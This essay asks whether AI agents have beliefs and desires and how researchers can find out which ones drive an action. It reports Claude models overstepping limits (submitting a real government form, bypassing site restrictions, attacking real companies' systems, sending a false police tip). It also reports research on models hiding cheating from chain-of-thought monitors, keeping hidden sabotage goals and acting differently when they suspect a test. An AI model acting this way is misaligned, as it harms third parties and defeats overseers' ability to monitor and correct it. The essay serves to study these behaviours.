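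Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive evidence in games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously been the one responding to an offer. It may have learned what it is like to receive a poor offer and adjusted its strategy. But the earlier round was also part of the text it was continuing, so the change could be another case of sensitivity to wording. Behaviour over a much longer task would be better evidence.

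### Agents with memories and plans

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that the strongest candidates for having beliefs and desires are language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and filled with such agents.

Each agent began with a description of its job, relationships and goals. The program recorded what happened to the agent as English sentences in a file. The model, GPT-3.5, rated how important these memories were, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day, which it could revise if something unexpected happened. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions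 in its plans.

This agent is a much more capable version of the household robot with two lists. Observations add sentences to its file, those sentences lead to others, and the sentences combine with its stated goals to produce action. Its goals also help explain a series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common, as Bennett requires before we attribute a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on most theories, including Lewis's.

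They may be too quick to equate the sentences in the file with the agent's beliefs and desires. A sentence about the party fills the role of a desire only if the model reliably acts on it. If GPT-3.5 had ignored the goal and made the agent do something unrelated, the file would have been a record of what the programmers wanted. The Smallville agent did act on the goal, but we know this from its behaviour, since the labels in the program didn't guarantee it.

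Coding agents are a better test than Smallville because their tasks are real and difficult. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how such an agent divides a large task into smaller ones, writes code in several files, runs tests and tries something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that the agent wants the tests to pass and believes the fault is in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider it an open question whether such agents have beliefs and desires, for three reasons.

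The weakest of the three objections seems to be that a user's instructions set the agent's goal. If Blanca's boss asks her to book a room, she may want the room booked only because of the request, but that desire explains what she does next as well as any other would. The test for a desire is whether the agent now pursues the goal by various means, not where the goal came from.

Another objection is that many agents start every session with no memory of earlier ones. This limits how long any beliefs last, but it doesn't show that the agent has none during a session. A person who can't form new lasting memories can still want to eat lunch. A developer can also give an agent a file of notes, as Park and colleagues did, so the objection applies only to some agents.

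The remaining, more serious reason is that the influences on an agent's behavior can conflict, and there may be no settled order of priority among them. These influences include its original training on text, its later training as an assistant, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. An agent might try hard to make the tests pass, then abandon the task because of a stray sentence in one of the files. If this happened constantly, we could predict little from "it wants the tests to pass", and it would be better to describe the agent as a collection of separate tendencies.

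How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between agents. The small maze-solving agent described earlier, which sometimes went off to collect a useless key, is a doubtful case. An agent that works through a long programming task, recovers from its own mistakes and ignores distractions has states that do much of what desires do. Accepting a belief-desire theory of that agent is more reasonable than rejecting it, although the agent's desires may last no longer than the task.

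Some theories would still deny that language agents have beliefs and desires. On Schwitzgebel's view, an agent without conscious experience is at most a borderline believer, however well it writes code. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also mention psychofunctionalism, which defines the roles of belief and desire by the scientific study of human minds instead of everyday psychology. A language agent works so differently from a human brain that it might not fill those roles. This objection is close to Lycan's suggestion that "belief" may name a natural kind, as "gold" does, and improving an agent's performance would not answer it.

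## How can one find out what a particular model believes or wants?

Even if we accept that an agent has beliefs and desires, we may not know which of them explain a particular action. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. In one evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, Anthropic asked an unreleased research model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, the copy failed to open or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form on the government's website.

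At least three attributions would explain what it did:

- It believed that the real website was part of the simulation.
- It knew that the website was real, but believed that it was allowed to submit the form there.
- It knew that the website was real and that it wasn't allowed to submit the form, but it cared more about finishing the task.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. A model that mistook the real site for a simulation needs clearer signs that the site is real, and one that thought it had permission needs better instructions. If it cared more about finishing, neither change would help much, and Anthropic would have to change the model's training.

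Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. A model that wrongly thought it had permission would persist in the same way, so persistence doesn't establish the third explanation. A model may also be mistaken about what an action will do. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted forms that it should have left unsent, because it expected the button to lead to one more confirmation page.

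### Asking the model

The obvious method is to ask the model, and for ordinary facts this works well enough. If a chatbot says in many differently worded conversations that coffee contains caffeine, and nothing suggests that it is lying, we should attribute that belief to it.

A model's account of its own past actions is harder to rely on, because the model may work out a plausible story from the record, as any other reader could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

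Anthropic later questioned one of these models about the machine it had attacked. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that 79 per cent of the model's answers described the machine as built for the exercise, and the other 21 per cent described it as real but still part of the exercise. No answer described it as probably belonging to an unrelated third party.

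The model gave conflicting answers about whether the machine was real, but it consistently described the machine as part of the exercise, so the answers support attributing that belief to it. Alone, they would be weak evidence, since a model might give the same answers to excuse itself. But the reasoning the model wrote during the attack supports the same conclusion, since only 1 per cent of its passages mentioned that the target might belong to an unrelated third party.

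Measuring how confident a model is raises further problems. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, summarise an argument by Keeling and Street that all three of the usual methods are unreliable. One is to ask the model for a number, but chance affects which number it writes. Another is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The count depends on a setting called the temperature, T, which controls how often the chatbot's program picks less likely tokens. The program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4:

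- If T is 1, the chatbot says "yes" 60 per cent of the time.
- If T is 0.5, it says "yes" 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69 per cent of the time.
- If T is 2, it says "yes" √0.6 ÷ (√0.6 + √0.4), or about 55 per cent of the time.

The network is the same in all three cases, so these percentages can't all be its degree of belief. The remaining method is to read the probabilities directly, but the model assigns them to words rather than propositions. "Yes" and "Certainly" express the same belief, and a reply that begins with "I" could go on to affirm or deny it. Smolin and Wilder's approach of finding one hidden number that underlies many different answers is better, because it doesn't depend on the model's response to a single wording.

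### What a model writes while reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls this a unique opportunity for safety, because people can monitor the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The text has an advantage over a later interview because the model writes it before acting and continues from it, so it can be one of the causes of the action.

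Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what guides its behaviour by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, measured "covert actions" such as lying, breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. This is good evidence that the remarks expressed something that guided the models' behaviour.

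A model's written reasoning can also help settle what it was trying to do. While working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The tip alone would not have shown which it was doing. Anthropic adds that further analysis may change its view.

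Drawing conclusions from what a model leaves out is much riskier. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but explained their choices without mentioning the pattern.

Training can make such omissions more common. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They then penalised it whenever a second model, which read its reasoning, found signs that it intended to cheat. The model went on cheating but learned to hide its intention. Anyone who read only its reasoning would have overestimated how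 much the cheating had declined. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

A model might also disguise its reasoning on purpose. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, reports on an OpenAI-led study from March 2026 that told 13 models to control how they expressed their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. Their success rates ranged from 0.1 to about 15 per cent, which suggests that they would have struggled to hide much. That may change, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. Their results come from tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs on new models before release.

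### Truth probes

A model's activations may contain information that it never writes down. Researchers have therefore tried to build truth probes, which classify statements as true or false from the activations they produce. The method has four steps:

1. Collect simple statements and label each one true or false. "China is bigger than the Vatican" is true, and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" is false.
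2. Feed each statement to the model and record its activations at one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone.
4. Test it on new statements.

The simplest probes multiply each number in the activations by a weight, add up the results, and classify the statement as true if the total is above a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers may call a "truth direction" if the probe works.

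A probe can succeed by tracking a property that correlates with truth instead of truth itself. Friedman and Duede (2026) mention being reasonable, being common knowledge and being widely believed by experts in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Most true statements in a typical training set also have these properties. Researchers can separate truth from popularity by testing the probe on popular mistakes, such as the claim that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. A probe that tracks truth should classify this claim as false, while one that tracks popular opinion should classify it as true.

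Early truth probes failed an even simpler test. Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes trained on plain statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Millière and Buckner suggest that such a probe may have learned to detect something like whether a sentence is simple, positive and of the kind found on Wikipedia.

Scoring worse than chance is odd, because a probe that had learned nothing relevant should get about half the answers right. *Truth is Universal*, a later paper by Bürger and colleagues, suggests how it can happen. It reports two directions in the activations, one that tracks truth in general and another that also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

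A simplified version shows the effect. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations contain both t and t × p, and the probe gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6:

| Statement | t | t × p | Total | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee contains caffeine. | 1 | 1 | 1 | True |
| Milk contains caffeine. | −1 | −1 | −1 | False |
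| Milk does not contain caffeine. | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | False |
| Coffee does not contain caffeine. | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | True |

If all the training statements are affirmative, t and t × p are always equal, so the training doesn't favour either one. A probe that relies on t × p gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. Training it on both kinds of statement would force it to rely on t.

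Newer results are more encouraging. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that in large enough models, a direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones, and that it carries over from one set of statements to another. By changing the activations, they could also make a model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false. Bürger and colleagues report that their general truth direction works for new topics and kinds of statement. The failure on negations was therefore a fault in particular probes and does not prove that models lack a general representation of truth.

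A reliable probe for truth would still not be a probe for belief, because a model can have false beliefs. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe for its beliefs should classify that statement as true. If a probe classifies it as false and the model asserts it anyway, the model may be lying, or the probe may be tracking something other than the model's beliefs. Researchers need further evidence to tell which.

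### Standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an inner state should meet to be called a representation of belief.

- **Accuracy.** The state should track the truth on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** A model's representations should be consistent with each other. The probe in the table fails here, because it classifies both "Coffee contains caffeine" and its negation as true.
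- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as coffee, geography and football.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state to produce its output.

The last of these comes closest to the functional role of belief, because a state could meet the other three without affecting what the model does. It also has the weakest evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing after several of the newer results, think it is unclear whether models use the truth directions that probes have found.

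Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by changing that state, as they did with the Othello network. Millière and Buckner extend this test to mistakes, with an example from grammar. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". It may have represented the subject as plural, or represented it correctly and made the error later. A probe can show which number the activations encode. If they encode "plural", and changing only that to "singular" makes the model write "is", the error probably came from a false representation. If they already encode "singular", the error arose at a later step, as it did with the stuck valve in McCarthy's heating system.

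### Implanting a belief

Another way to check these methods is to give a model a belief on purpose and see how well it takes. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on documents that another language model had written, all of which were consistent with a false claim. They then tested three things:

- whether the model relied on the claim in tasks several steps removed from it, such as rough numerical estimates;
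- whether it held on to the claim when someone challenged it, or when it had to examine the claim critically;
- whether probes found that it represented the claim in the same way as things it really knew.

Suppose researchers train a model on documents that say tea has ten times as much caffeine as coffee. If the model has only memorised the sentence, it will repeat it when someone asks about tea. If it believes the claim, it will also advise a user who can't sleep to switch from tea to coffee, and will keep giving that advice after the user says it sounds wrong.

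The training often produced beliefs that passed all these tests. Stating the claim in the prompt, or editing the network's weights directly, did not produce beliefs as deep. When the claim contradicted basic facts about the world, the model gave up the trained belief more easily, and the probes could distinguish it from genuine knowledge. These results support the idea that a belief is evident in a wide range of effects, and that we should distrust any single answer. But Slocum and colleagues knew which claim to look for, and someone investigating an ordinary model usually doesn't.

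Implanted goals can be harder to remove than they look. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo gave one model the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Further training suppressed the sabotage, but it came back when the researchers used prompts designed to bring it out. Someone who tested the model only with ordinary prompts might have concluded that the goal was gone.

### Should we start from the inside?

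Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets a more ambitious target, which is to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes such as belief, desire and degree of confidence. One central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes as they change. For the model with the form, the log might contain "believes that the practice copy has closed", then "believes that this is the real website", then "wants to submit the form". As Millière and Buckner explain, Chalmers allows the attitudes to be "generalised" ones that leave out some features of human belief and desire, so the project can proceed before philosophers agree on whether models have minds.

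Such a log would settle the case of the form, but present methods are far from producing one. A probe tests only for the categories that researchers chose when they trained it, and that choice affects the results. Friedman and Duede point out that probes of the network trained on Othello give very different results depending on whether researchers label the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

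Friedman and Duede think that evidence from inside a model can't establish what it believes unless researchers also study how the model behaves in many different circumstances. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Belief and acceptance both guide what a person says, and both are fairly consistent, so a probe might not distinguish them.

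Behaviour can help distinguish belief from acceptance. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A lawyer might argue in court that her client is innocent but still refuse to lend him her car. A model in a cybersecurity exercise might accept that everything around it is simulated because it was told so. To find out whether it believes this, researchers could keep the evidence the same and make a mistake more harmful. If the model then starts checking whether its target is real, it had probably only accepted the claim.

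Evidence about plans is just as hard to interpret in isolation. Friedman and Duede discuss a study by Williams of how Claude writes rhymes. When Claude has settled on "hat" as the last word of a line, the alternative "cat" still affects the words in between. Williams takes this to count against a real commitment to "hat". Friedman and Duede reply that people who make plans often keep a Plan B open, and choose how to carry out Plan A with that in mind. An experiment that blocked "hat" halfway through the line could help, since a planner with a fallback should be able to finish smoothly with "cat".

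They also borrow a lesson from neuroscience. Researchers studying how weakly electric fish process signals first applied electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals mostly come from other fish, and that prey produce much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

Friedman and Duede also suggest that researchers can answer many practical questions without deciding whether models have mental states at all. They cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models about moral and political issues, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as one between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, their stated opinions had shifted significantly, and so had their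 choices. This gives operators a reason to be careful after a long conversation, whatever the models really believed.

Friedman and Duede are right that evidence from inside a model has to be tied to its behaviour. On a functional view, no one is justified in calling an activation pattern a belief until they know what it does, and a single experiment shows very little of that. But rival attributions can predict the same choices, as the work on inferring rewards showed, and changing the activations may then be the only way to tell them apart.

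### A test for the submitted form

Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. A severe test of a hypothesis is one that the hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The original evaluation did not severely test any of the three explanations of why the model submitted the form, because all three predict that it would.

Anthropic could instead rebuild the evaluation on a closed network that contains a copy of the government website, so that no form reaches a real office. The practice form would fail as before. Researchers would then add one or both of two sentences to the instructions:

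| Added to the instructions | If it took the site for a simulation | If it thought it had permission | If it cared more about finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Submits | Submits | Submits |
| "The public website is real." | Stops | Submits | Submits |
| "Never submit the form on the real website." | Submits | Stops | Submits |
| Both sentences | Stops | Stops | Submits |

The predictions in the first column assume that the model already knows it shouldn't submit real forms. If the model stops only when given both sentences, it was probably wrong about both the website and the permission.

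A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so researchers would need to repeat each version many times. Suppose the model submits the form in 40 of 100 runs with the original instructions, 38 when it is also told that the website is real, 3 when it is instead told not to submit the form there, and 2 when it is told both. Those results would strongly favour the explanation that the model thought it had permission.

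A model that kept submitting in every version might care more about finishing, or it might have overlooked the added sentences. Its written reasoning could show that it had noticed them. Researchers could also tell it that reporting a broken practice form counts as completing the task, so that a model that wanted to finish could easily do so without submitting anything.

Two of the cybersecurity incidents were close to accidental versions of this test. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes a research model that at first thought it was on a simulated internet. When it recognised the name of a real company, it changed its mind and treated the company as off limits. An older Claude model realised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission because it could reach the company's system from the test network.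 It stopped only when researchers clearly told it that it didn't. The research model's behaviour matches the prediction in the table for a model that thinks its target is part of a simulation, and the older model's behaviour matches the prediction for one that thinks it has permission.

A desire to finish the task may have shaped these beliefs. Anthropic found what it calls biased reasoning in the incidents, meaning that a model interpreted the evidence selectively to reach whatever conclusion let it continue. A model could sincerely believe that it had permission, but only because it wanted to finish. To test for this, researchers could give the model equally ambiguous evidence about permission in two kinds of task. In one, having permission would let it finish. In the other, it could finish only if it lacked permission, for instance because the task was to list the sites that it must not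 use. If it concluded that it had permission in the first and lacked it in the second, its desire to finish would be shaping its beliefs.

### When the model suspects a test

A rebuilt website on a closed network is a simulation, and a capable model may notice this. The model may submit the form because it has worked out that no real office will receive it, or stop because it thinks somebody is checking. Researchers need to know whether the model believes it is in a test before they can interpret either result.

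In the study by OpenAI and Apollo, the models often speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested, The Decoder reports. A model might raise this possibility without believing it, or raise it and then ignore it. But researchers can't assume that a model believes their scenarios are real.

What the model thinks the test is for also matters. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six models respected warnings. They compared a safety test with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They did so in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

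All six models behaved worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, though one might expect them to behave better. Their guesses about the test's purpose suggest a reason. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they presumably took the warning for a planted instruction and thought they were supposed to ignore it.

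If that is right, many of the failures came from a false belief about the examiner's purpose, not from indifference to warnings. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match the test cases with real ones, and that six models are a small sample. The runs in which the model guessed right may also have differed from the others in other ways. Telling the models what the test was for in a random half of the runs would help settle whether the guess made the difference.

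Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real transcripts from inside the company. It also admits that its measures of whether models suspect a test are imperfect, and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think. Infobae reports that OpenAI found that even when a simulation is based on real conversations, a model may recognise it because the simulated replies from its tools are inconsistent.

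Researchers can edit suspicion out of a model's written reasoning, as OpenAI and Apollo did, but this can't be relied on if the model suspects a test without writing so. The model may also suspect any further behavioural tests. A probe of its activations might therefore be especially useful, but if researchers train the probe on activations labelled "test" and "real use", it may learn to recognise clumsy simulations whether or not the model has noticed anything. To show that the probe detects the model's suspicion, they would have to reduce the activity it picks out and check that the model then treats warnings in the test as it treats them in real use.
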